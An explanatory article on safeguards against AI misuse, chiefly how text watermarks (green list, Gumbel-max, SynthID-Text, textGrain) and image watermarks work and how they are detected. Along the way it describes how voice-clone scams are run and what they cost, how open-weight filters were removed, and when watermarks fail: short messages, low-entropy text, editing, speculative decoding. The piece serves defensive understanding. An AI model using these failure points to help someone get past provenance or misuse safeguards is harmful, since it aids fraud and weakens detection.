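# Watermarks, access controls and other safeguards against the misuse of AI models

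## What it means to make misuse harder

Safeguards against misuse are features of an AI model, or of the service around it, that make the model harder to use for harm. They are usually built in by the provider, the company or group that makes the model available. Some safeguards mark what a model produces so that people can recognise it later. Others limit what the model will do or who may use it. Providers worry about misuses ranging from fraud and fake sexual images to cyberattacks and help with building weapons.

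*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Under this definition, a fraudster who uses a model to produce fake invoices has misused it, while a lawyer who unknowingly files a brief with court cases invented by the same model has only made a mistake. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "harmful" is a value judgement, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

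Fraud is such a case. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 that involved AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported across all complaints. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI total. Calls that imitate the voice of a relative in distress cost victims a little over $5 million.

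These numbers depend on victims noticing that AI was used. Investment scams of every kind took more than $8 billion. The FBI reads the gap between that sum and the $632 million as a sign that many victims do not realise AI played a part, but it could just as well mean that most of those scams used no AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, also found little systematic data on how often AI-enabled crime happens, partly because embarrassed victims do not report it.

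### One scam in four steps

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes how criminals used an AI copy of a young woman's voice to convince her family that someone had kidnapped her. A scam like this must succeed at four steps.

1. *Get a capable tool.* The scammer needs access to software that can copy a voice from a recording.
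2. *Produce a usable output.* The software has to accept the recording and the script, and return speech that sounds like the daughter.
3. *Have it work on the victim.* A parent has to pick up the phone, believe the voice and pay.
4. *Avoid the consequences.* The scammer has to collect the money, keep it and stay out of reach of the police.

Anderljung and Hazell describe a similar sequence, the "Misuse Chain", whose three links are the capabilities someone needs, the harm, and society's response to it. It is useful to split the capabilities into a tool and an output, because a service can give a customer access and still refuse a request.

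The scammer also needs several things that no AI provider controls, such as a recording of the daughter, the parent's number and an account that can receive a ransom. Defences can target these instead. Anderljung and Hazell point to chemical weapons, where export controls mostly restrict the ingredients rather than information about toxicity. For the fake kidnapping, the expert in Arshad's article recommends a family safe word.

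### What a safeguard can do to each step

*Prevention* means stopping the scammer from getting the tool or from producing anything usable with it. A voice service can try to do the first by admitting only customers whose identity it has checked, and the second by refusing to copy a voice without the speaker's consent.

*Detection* means that someone recognises the output as AI-made. It can keep the call from working on the victim, but only if the parent finds out before paying. A laboratory result the next morning may help the police, but by then the money has gone. People are poor at detecting cloned voices by ear. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people took AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, and the marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed says that a familiar voice lowers our defences. So the warning has to come from software that checks the call as it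 happens, or from a question that only the real daughter could answer.

*Tracing misuse to a person* makes it harder for that person to avoid the consequences. Tracing requires more than detection, because proving that a particular company's model produced a recording doesn't identify the customer who ordered it. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a provider could make its model's text traceable to its source in case law enforcement presents a warrant. Bengio and colleagues consider tracing difficult in general, and more so when a scammer runs the model on a private computer.

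*Deterrence* comes before any of the steps. A would-be scammer expects to face the consequences and so never starts. This effect depends on tracing and punishment, and on scammers knowing about the risk. But Anderljung and Hazell argue that ways of catching misuse often work best when few people know the details, much as speed cameras become less effective once drivers learn where they are. A provider can perhaps get some of both benefits by announcing that it traces outputs without explaining how.

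Some misuse does harm without deceiving anyone. Bengio and colleagues stress that sexual images of children do harm even when every viewer knows that a model made them. Recognising such an image as synthetic may help an investigation, but it does not undo the harm. Safeguards against these images therefore have to rely much more on prevention than safeguards against telephone scams do.

### Marks on outputs and limits on use

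Marks on outputs are the first of the two large families of safeguard. A watermark is a signal hidden in the text, picture or sound, which a matching detector can find. Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. Neither stops anyone from making a fake, and both help only afterwards, if somebody looks for them. A social media platform can then label the picture, or an investigator can learn which company's model to ask about. Anderljung and Hazell describe watermarks as a measure at the capabilities stage whose benefit comes later in the chain. A mark that identifies only the model helps with detection, but to help trace a person, it must also lead back to a particular user.

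Limits on use act earlier, when someone tries to get the tool or produce the output. Anderljung and Hazell separate *usage* restrictions, which make certain outputs hard for anyone to get, from *user* restrictions, which keep certain people out. Usage restrictions include training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers for forbidden content. User restrictions include identity checks, closing suspicious accounts, and vetted access, where a provider opens a model or an ability only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Records of who asked for what can also help with tracing, so a single account system may contribute to several effects.

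Limits also hinder honest users. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell call this general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios. The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The *targetedness ratio* measures how much more the safeguard affects misuse than legitimate use. It is the share of misuses caught over the share of legitimate uses caught by mistake, multiplied by the average effect on a misuse over the average effect on a legitimate use. If the product is above 1, the safeguard removes more harm than benefit. Watermarks tend to do well on targetedness because honest users hardly notice them. A crude filter can do badly even when it blocks most misuse, because legitimate requests usually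 far outnumber harmful ones.

### Where the model runs

A provider's control over a model depends on who holds it. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes how likely each possible next token is, one of them is added to the text, and the process repeats. Text watermarks are hidden in those choices. The computation uses the model's weights, numbers adjusted during training that determine the output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them has a working model.

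In a hosted service, the model's weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can screen it, log it, close the account that sent it and improve the safeguards for all users at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users run it privately, so the provider sees none of their requests, and any safeguards that came with the model are on a machine the user controls. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The provider also cannot take the weights back. Bengio and colleagues list seven grades of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are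 free to everybody, but for misuse the most important distinction is whether the weights have left the provider's control.

### Casual misusers and determined attackers

Whether a safeguard works depends largely on who is trying to get past it. Casual misusers use whatever tool is at hand and give up if a safeguard blocks them. Bengio and colleagues say schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and these pupils are probably fairly casual misusers. A determined attacker has the time, skill or money to work around a safeguard or switch tools. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to run the scams. A refusal from one AI service would inconvenience an operation of that size but not stop it.

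Most misusers fall somewhere between the two, and they may have some of the resources but not others. A gang may have money but no programmers, while a bored student may be able to program but have no money. People can also rely on the work of someone more determined. The pupil with the nudify app could not have removed the filter from an image model, but the app's maker has already found a model that will produce the picture.

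A measure can therefore work against some users but not others. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a dangerous model from a website that distributes open-weight models is a significant barrier to many casual users, but motivated people can find a copy that someone else has kept or posted elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose that the voice scammer has a 0.9 chance of getting a capable tool, a 0.8 chance of producing a convincing clone, a 0.3 chance that the call works on the parent, and a 0.9 chance of avoiding the consequences. The figures are invented. Each one is the chance of passing a step after passing those before it, so they multiply:

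0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.194

About 19 attempts in 100 succeed. A warning on the parent's phone that halves the chance of the call working, from 0.3 to 0.15, also halves the product, to about 0.097, so fewer than 10 attempts in 100 succeed. That gain lasts only while the scammer makes the same number of calls. If the scammer makes 200 calls instead of 100, about 19 succeed again, and the warning's only lasting effect is that each success takes twice as many calls.

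How much protection that gives depends on what a call costs. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system for "vishing" (voice phishing) that connects a language model to a synthetic voice and a telephone line. They estimated that an attacker would pay about $0.39 per call whatever the outcome, most of it for the voice, and between $0.50 and $1.16 per successful call, depending on how wary the victim was. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) reported a similar cost, under $0.75 per success, with agents that completed 36% of their scams. Many of the failures were technical, such as a wrongly transcribed password, so the 36% is a poor measure of how easily people fall for a voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how listeners perceive synthetic voices in phone scams, notes the same gap in earlier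 work, which measured attack success and cost but not whether the voice seemed authentic.

At $0.39 a call, the scammer in the example pays about $2 per success without the warning and $4 with it. The average loss in AI-related complaints in the FBI's category for romance scams and distress calls was roughly $30,000. The comparison is rough, since the $0.39 leaves out the work of choosing a victim and moving the money, and romance scams can go on for months. Even so, an extra $2 per success will not make the scam unprofitable. The warning would matter far more if each call took an hour of a skilled person's time. It also matters more against a casual misuser, who may try once, fail and lose interest. The chance of success on a single attempt is nearly all that matters for that person, while the time and money needed for another attempt matter at least as much for a determined attacker.

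Extra calls do not make up for every safeguard, though. A scammer usually obtains a tool once and uses it for many calls, so someone who cannot get a capable tool gains nothing by making more calls. Repetition also makes the last step, avoiding capture, harder. If each successful scam carries an independent one-in-ten risk of capture, the chance of still being free after seven victims is 0.9^7, or about 48%. A scammer who doubles the number of calls to offset the warning reaches the seventh victim just as soon as before, and each further victim adds to the risk.

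## How a watermark is hidden in text

The provider hides a watermark in the random choices that produce the text, one token at a time. The watermarked answer contains no odd characters or visible label.

### How a model picks its next token

Suppose a language model has produced the words "The weather today was cold and". It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "overcast", 30% for "grey" and 20% for "windy", treating each word as one token. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 gives "overcast", one between 0.5 and 0.8 gives "grey", and a higher one gives "windy". If the words were "The capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability would fall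 on "Berlin", so almost any random number would give that word.

Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, explains the watermark in Anthropic's Claude models as a special way of setting the seed. The software computes the seed from a secret key and the last few tokens of the text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, used the last four tokens in their experiments. The resulting numbers look random to anyone without the key. Someone who has the key can recompute the numbers at each position in a finished text and test whether the words fit them better than they would by chance. The test doesn't require the model, so it takes little compute.

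The schemes below all depend on a key in this way, but they differ in how the keyed numbers affect the choice of token.

### The green list

The simplest scheme to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It computes a seed from the previous token.
2. It uses the seed to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share *g* of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
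3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

With δ = 2, each green token's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4 (*e* squared) before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change at every step, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next, and the watermark doesn't favour a fixed set of words.

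The same constant has little effect where the model is nearly certain. If "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, while every alternative is green, the model still outputs it 99.3% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a "hard" version that bans red tokens completely. This version is easier to detect, but it can prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

To look for the mark, a detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Text written without knowledge of the lists should contain about a share *g* of them. The test measures how far the count, *G*, in a text of *n* tokens exceeds that expectation:

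z = (G − gn) / √(ng(1 − g))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and 60% of the tokens in a passage are green. At 200 tokens, that is 120 green tokens instead of the expected 100, and z is 2.83. At 800 tokens, z is 5.66, because for a fixed percentage of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the passage's length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. At 60% green, a passage needs 400 tokens to reach it.

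Their own test texts carried a much stronger signal. With *g* at 0.5 and δ at 2, the small language model OPT-1.3B wrote 200-token continuations of news articles. About 80% of the tokens were green, and 98.4% of the texts passed the threshold. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating something it had memorised. A detector should count each repeated pair of tokens only once. Otherwise a human-written article that keeps mentioning Barack Obama could look marked because "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack".

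Raising the odds of words on the green list makes the model use its second-best words more often. For example, if a word has a 10% chance and its only alternative has a 90% chance, δ = 2 raises the less likely word's chance to about 17%, averaged over all the ways to divide the vocabulary in half. A smaller δ reduces this effect but also weakens the signal.

### Gumbel-max

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method, now known as Gumbel-max, that avoids this trade-off. It keeps the model's probabilities and replaces only the random numbers.

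Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, give the rule in one line. The key and the preceding tokens assign each candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The software raises each *R* to the power of 1/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability, and emits the token with the highest result. Suppose that the key gives "overcast" 0.4, "grey" 0.8 and "windy" 0.6:

- overcast: 0.4^(1/0.5) = 0.16
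- grey: 0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48
- windy: 0.6^(1/0.2) ≈ 0.08

"Grey" wins. With a different key or different preceding words, "overcast" could have won, and over all possible keys it wins exactly 50% of the time. Sander and colleagues explain why by describing the rule as a race. Each token runs a distance of −ln *R* at a speed equal to its probability. These distances follow an exponential distribution, so a token's chance of finishing first equals its share of the total speed. Since the speeds add up to 1, each token's chance of winning is its original probability.

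The detector recomputes *R* for each token in the text and gives the token a score of −ln(1 − *R*). Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Watermarked text averages more, because the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *R*. When two tokens are equally likely, the one with the higher *R* is always chosen, and the average score is 1.5. With four equally likely tokens, it is about 2.1. When only one token is possible, it is chosen whatever its *R*, so the average is 1 and the position provides no evidence of a watermark.

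Researchers call a scheme like this *distortion-free*, meaning that, averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. However, a provider usually runs its service with one key, and under Gumbel-max the key and the preceding words determine every token. A user who sends the same prompt ten times therefore gets the same answer each time. Later schemes restore some of the variety.

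### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, introduced by Dathathri and colleagues, picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software first draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token may appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher score for that round wins the match, with ties broken at random.

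A tournament with two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose that the software draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy", and that the key gives these scores:

| Token | Model's probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| grey | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 20% | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, "grey" beats the first copy of "overcast" and "windy" beats the second, so "overcast" is eliminated even though the model gave it the highest probability. In round 2, "windy" beats "grey" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word.

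The detector looks up the scores of the tokens in the text and averages them over all rounds and positions, without replaying the tournament. "Windy" contributes two 1s. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, since its author chose the words without regard to the scores, while marked text averages more.

If both candidates in a match are the same word, that word goes through. If they differ, each is equally likely, over all possible keys, to have the higher score and go through. A word's chance of going through therefore equals its chance of entering.

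This no longer holds with three candidates in a match. Suppose two of them are "overcast" and one is "grey". Both copies of "overcast" share a single score, so "grey" wins 5 times in 12 instead of the 4 in 12 expected from a fair draw. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an optional setting that strengthens the watermark but lowers text quality somewhat. Google uses two candidates per match in its Gemini chatbot.

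Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before. Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the key favours "overcast" in round 1. "Overcast" then fills about 75% of the places in round 2, so the next set of scores has less influence on the choice. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Actually running a 30-round tournament would require more than a billion candidates for every token, but the software can directly calculate how each round changes the probabilities. In a test with Google's Gemma 7B model, this added 0.57% to the time per token.

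### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, leaves part of each token choice to randomness that the key doesn't determine. The parameter β limits how much of the token's entropy the key can use. Entropy measures how open a choice is. An even choice between two tokens has one bit of entropy, and a choice with only one possible outcome has none.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the procedure, which has four stages:

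1. The key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table of random numbers with one row per block and a fixed number of columns.
2. The software adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
3. It builds a second table of the same shape that holds probabilities. Each row must add up to its block's probability, and all columns must have equal totals. Within those limits, the software moves as much probability as the budget allows to cells whose random numbers are high.
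4. The key selects a column. The software draws a block from that column's probabilities with fresh randomness, and then a token from the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

In the smallest possible case, "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, each word has its own block, and there are two columns. If β is 0, each of the four cells holds 25%, and the column makes no difference. If β is 1, the first column might always give "overcast" and the second always "grey". With β at about 0.28, the first column gives "overcast" 80% of the time and the second gives "grey" 80% of the time. Each word still has a 50% chance over both columns, so the scheme doesn't change their overall probabilities. Knowing the column reduces the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.72, and the key accounts for the other 0.28 bits.

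To detect the watermark, the software rebuilds the table of random numbers, looks up the number for each token's block in the selected column, and checks whether these numbers are unusually high across the text. A user who repeats a prompt can get different answers because each run uses fresh randomness.

The design makes the signal weaker in predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model a text of *n* tokens in which about a fraction *n*^−p of the positions still carry the mark after editing, and the model's chance of not picking its most likely token is about *n*^−q. If the table has a fixed number of columns, textGrain is reliably detectable in long texts only when p + q is below 1/2, while Gumbel-max needs only 2p + q below 1. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, for example, only the Gumbel-max mark is detectable. They attribute this to the small number of columns, since they can construct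 another scheme that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable. These theorems describe what happens as texts grow ever longer, so they don't give a detection rate for a 200-token email.

### Why facts, code and proofreading carry little signal

Each of these schemes needs positions where more than one token would do. For schemes that don't tilt the odds, *Improve the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) shows that a watermark's strength cannot exceed the entropy of the choice of token. Strength here is the average difference between the keyed probabilities and the model's own. Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text both reach the maximum. Sander and colleagues prove a related limit, that a distortion-free scheme cannot gain more evidence from a token than the entropy its key removes. A better detector can therefore only make fuller use of the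 signal already in the text.

The limit is severe for factual text. If "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9% and a single alternative has the remaining 0.1%, the choice contains about 0.011 bits of entropy. Nearly 90 such tokens would be needed to match the entropy of one even choice between "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next.

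Code has the same problem. After the start of a standard loop, the programming language and convention fix most of what follows, and a wrong token may break the program. Comments and variable names leave more freedom. A watermark is therefore a poor way to recognise malicious code, even if the model that wrote it watermarks everything it produces.

When a model lightly proofreads a text, most of the words still come from a person. Suppose that a model corrects 10 tokens in a 600-token letter, and that a green-list watermark makes all 10 green. About half of the other 590 are green by chance, which makes about 305 in total, compared with the 300 expected without a watermark. The z-score is 0.41, far too low to detect the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts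 could mark them as AI-generated. That is a real possibility for translations, where Claude chooses every word, but much less likely when Claude only corrects a few commas.

The available entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range of likely tokens further. Kirchenbauer's 98.4% came from a small model without such training, so it probably overstates what the same scheme would achieve now.

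Detection therefore works better against some misusers than others. A long fabricated news story gives a detector many tokens to count, but a phishing text of 80 tokens would reach a z of only 1.8 at 60% green. The sender needs no skill to keep a message that short.

### Where providers use text watermarks

Google was the first to use a text watermark at scale, and had SynthID-Text running in Gemini by October 2024. Other large providers followed in 2026, when an EU requirement to mark AI-generated text took effect.

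Anthropic announced its version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. The watermark applies worldwide because, the company says, it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU from 2 August carry the mark from the start. Older models were to get it over the next few months.

OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October 2026 it said that eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex would start carrying the textGrain watermark in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

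OpenAI's own test results support that caution. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, in unedited text, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) on psychology, a favourable subject, and about 95% of 400-token passages. The target false positive rate was 1%, meaning that the detector should wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100 unmarked passages. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", which is consistent with the entropy limit.

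OpenAI also said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it gave no figures. Sander and colleagues, who work on a rival scheme at Meta, compared the schemes using a Qwen model. They adjusted the schemes to produce equally varied answers and set a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. With either SynthID-Text or textGrain, the watermark was detectable in 89% of 200-token answers.

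The results were worse with *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up large models. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large one checks them and replaces those it rejects. The replacements often lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. In the tests by Sander and colleagues, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's own method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding raised detection to 84%, but each round of drafting yielded about 5% fewer tokens. Meta's scheme reached 89% without that loss. The comparison comes from the developers of Meta's scheme, and commercial services may use different settings. Still, it shows that a provider may have to choose between a faster service and a more detectable watermark.

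None of these deployments identifies a user. Anthropic says its watermark and key contain no information about a person, an organisation or a chat, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI mark.

### Do watermarks make the writing worse?

The technology writer John Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. For example, "He leaped at the chance" differs in meaning from "He jumped at the opportunity". Gruber wants a model to choose the most precise word every time, within the limits of speed and cost, and thinks any choice made to hide a signal damages the text.

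He describes a green-list method, in which the model becomes a little more likely at each step to choose a green word than a red one, like a coin that lands on one side 51 times in 100. His objection to this kind of scheme is sound, because the green list does promote words that the model rated lower. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose the soft version over the hard one to limit that harm.

Anthropic replies that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness. Without the watermark, Claude would still use a random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey", and the watermark doesn't make it use an obscure synonym such as "nubilous". The company compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows the digits could later work out how the players got their moves.

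This answers most of the objection, because a watermark that doesn't change the odds will often change the model's words but on average won't make them worse. Gruber's demand for the best word at every point is a complaint about random sampling, which already picks the second or third choice some of the time. If a model always picked its most likely token, a distortion-free watermark would have no choices to influence and would leave no mark.

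Dathathri and colleagues also tested the watermark's effect on quality directly. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01 percentage points higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller controlled test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests, and the European Commission (2026) studied marking methods and concluded that they do not significantly lower text quality.

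Thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of prose quality, since few people would mark an answer down for saying "jumped" where "leaped" was better. The Gemini trial is therefore stronger evidence against a general decline in usefulness than against a slight loss of style. The mathematical argument is stronger on this point because it doesn't depend on what readers notice. If the probabilities stay the same, the average quality does too, however strict the reader.

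That guarantee is an average over all possible keys, though, and users get text made with a single key. If the same few words recur within an answer, so does the seed, and the repeated bias can make the text loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching the watermark off wherever a context has already appeared in that answer. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of variety across separate answers, so a writer who asks for five versions of a paragraph to pick the best may find them more alike than they would be without the watermark. textGrain's budget is meant to limit that loss.

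Anthropic's explanations probably added to the confusion. On its first support page, Anthropic promised that the mark would not affect meaning or quality but didn't explain how it worked, and Gruber initially guessed that it relied on invisible characters. In the later article, Anthropic says that only the randomness changes, but also refers to the watermark's "nudge", a word that better describes a green list. The distinction matters to users because SynthID-Text can run with or without tilting the odds. It tilts them when there are three or more candidates per match, and Gruber's objection would then apply. A reader cannot tell from a single answer which setting produced it, so users largely have to trust what the provider tells them.

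## Marks in images, sound and video, and signed file records

An image has much more room for a watermark than an 80-token phishing message. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Software can shift most of these values slightly without anyone noticing. But people also alter pictures more heavily than text. Cropping, filtering or screenshotting a picture can change all of these values at once, and the watermark has to survive that.

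A provider can also attach a signed record of origin to the file. The record holds far more information than a watermark but is easy to lose. OpenAI and Google now use both.

### Training an encoder and a detector together

Google adds its image watermark, SynthID-Image, after the image model has finished the picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that add and detect the watermark. The *encoder* takes a picture and returns a copy that looks the same but has slightly different pixel values. The *detector* takes any picture and returns a score, and a score above a threshold counts as a detection.

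No engineer designs the pattern by hand. The networks learn it together over many rounds of practice:

1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. The software alters both the marked copy and the original at random, for example by cropping or compressing them.
3. The detector scores both.
4. The training procedure adjusts the two networks so that the detector makes fewer mistakes, without letting the marked copy look too different from the original.

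Gowal and colleagues write the goal as a formula:

minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

x is the original picture, f is the encoder, g is the detector and τ is the random alteration. The penalty ℓ is high when the detector gives the wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked", and E averages the penalty over many pictures and alterations. d, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, must not exceed the limit ε. Without τ, the encoder could hide the mark in fine detail that the first round of compression would destroy.

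After training, engineers run the detector on many unmarked pictures and choose the threshold that gives the false positive rate they want.

The encoder needs no information about the model that made the picture, so Google can use one encoder and one detector for all its image models. Google can retrain the detector at any time, but it can't change the marks on pictures that people have already shared, so every future detector must still recognise the old marks. The method's other drawback is that it alters every picture it marks.

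### Planting a pattern in the noise

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with a grid of random numbers, called noise. They remove a little of the noise at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture is left. The starting noise influences the whole picture, so a provider can also watermark the picture by choosing the noise with a secret key, much as Gumbel-max marks text by choosing the random numbers.

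A detector looks for the mark by running the diffusion process backwards. It estimates the noise that the finished picture came from and checks that noise for the pattern.

Tree-Ring, a method from 2023, first applies a Fourier transform, which describes the grid of noise as a sum of waves with different widths and directions. It then changes some of the waves so that they form concentric rings when plotted, and converts the result back into noise. The rings are not visible in the picture. Their shape helps the mark survive rotation, because rotating a picture also rotates the plot of its waves, and the rings look the same when rotated.

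Gaussian Shading, from 2024, hides a message in the plus and minus signs of the numbers in a picture's starting noise. In ordinary noise, each number is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider scrambles the message with a key until it looks like random coin flips, then makes a number positive for each 1 and negative for each 0. The size of each number stays random. To anyone without the key, the result looks like ordinary noise, so the pictures are exactly as good as unmarked ones when averaged over all possible keys.

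Gowal and colleagues agree that such a method can fully preserve quality but point out that it can reduce variety, as a fixed key can in text. If a provider uses one key and one message for every picture, all the pictures start from the same arrangement of signs.

Google chose the trained encoder mainly for practical reasons. Detecting a mark in the noise requires running the diffusion model backwards, which takes a lot of computing. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, because social networks and search engines may want to check most of what people share. A mark in the noise also depends on the image model, so a company with many models might need many detectors.

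### Robustness, fidelity and capacity

Every method has to balance three properties. *Robustness* is how well the mark survives editing, *fidelity* is how closely the marked picture matches an unmarked one, and *capacity* is the number of bits the mark carries. For example, a large visible logo would be very robust but would ruin the picture.

Gaussian Shading illustrates the trade-off between capacity and robustness. Suppose the noise contains 16,384 numbers and, after some editing, the detector recovers each number's sign correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the message has 256 bits, the provider can store 64 copies of each bit, and a majority vote among the copies is right more than 99.9% of the time. A 4,096-bit message leaves room for only four copies of each bit, which lowers the vote's accuracy to about 78%.

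Tracing a picture to a particular user takes extra bits in the mark. Gowal and colleagues use the message to distinguish between image models, users and companies that license the system. Thirty-three bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different number. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google supplies to partners, stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

Reading all of those bits is harder than detecting the mark. After edits of random strength, the SynthID-O detector read 99.59% of bits correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read the full 136-bit message correctly in only about 57% of pictures. The real share is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures. A provider can also use some of the bits for error correction, which leaves fewer for the message. Google's system handles detection and reading separately, so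 it can detect the mark even when it can't read the message.

Gowal and colleagues tested robustness on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, including crops, rotations, filters, noise and compression. They compared SynthID-O with several published methods, setting each detector's threshold so that its false positive rate averaged 0.1% under the most severe edits. The table gives the true positive rates for SynthID-O and two of these methods, Meta's WAM and StegaStamp, which dates from 2020.

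| Method | Bits | All edits, random strength | All edits, most severe | Combined edits, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 32 | 90.62% | 83.37% | 55.96% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | about 72% | about 67% | about 27% |

Google ran this comparison on its own product and chose the 30 edits. It trains its networks to withstand a wide range of common edits, while the rival methods may have been trained on different ones. The size of the lead may therefore reflect the choice of test as much as the methods. The comparison is still good evidence that a watermark can survive ordinary editing without losing much capacity.

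To measure fidelity, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings for each method on 1,000 generated pictures. Raters saw either a marked or an unmarked picture and looked for visible flaws. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws and StegaStamp the most. StegaStamp's stronger mark let the detector find essentially every mark after noise or compression, but only about a quarter after crops, rotations and similar edits.

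Automated measures of image quality missed some flaws that people saw, especially small ones, so Google relies mainly on human judges. Its own team, who knew what to look for, compared marked and unmarked copies side by side. They aimed for a watermark so faint that they correctly identified the marked copy only about half the time.

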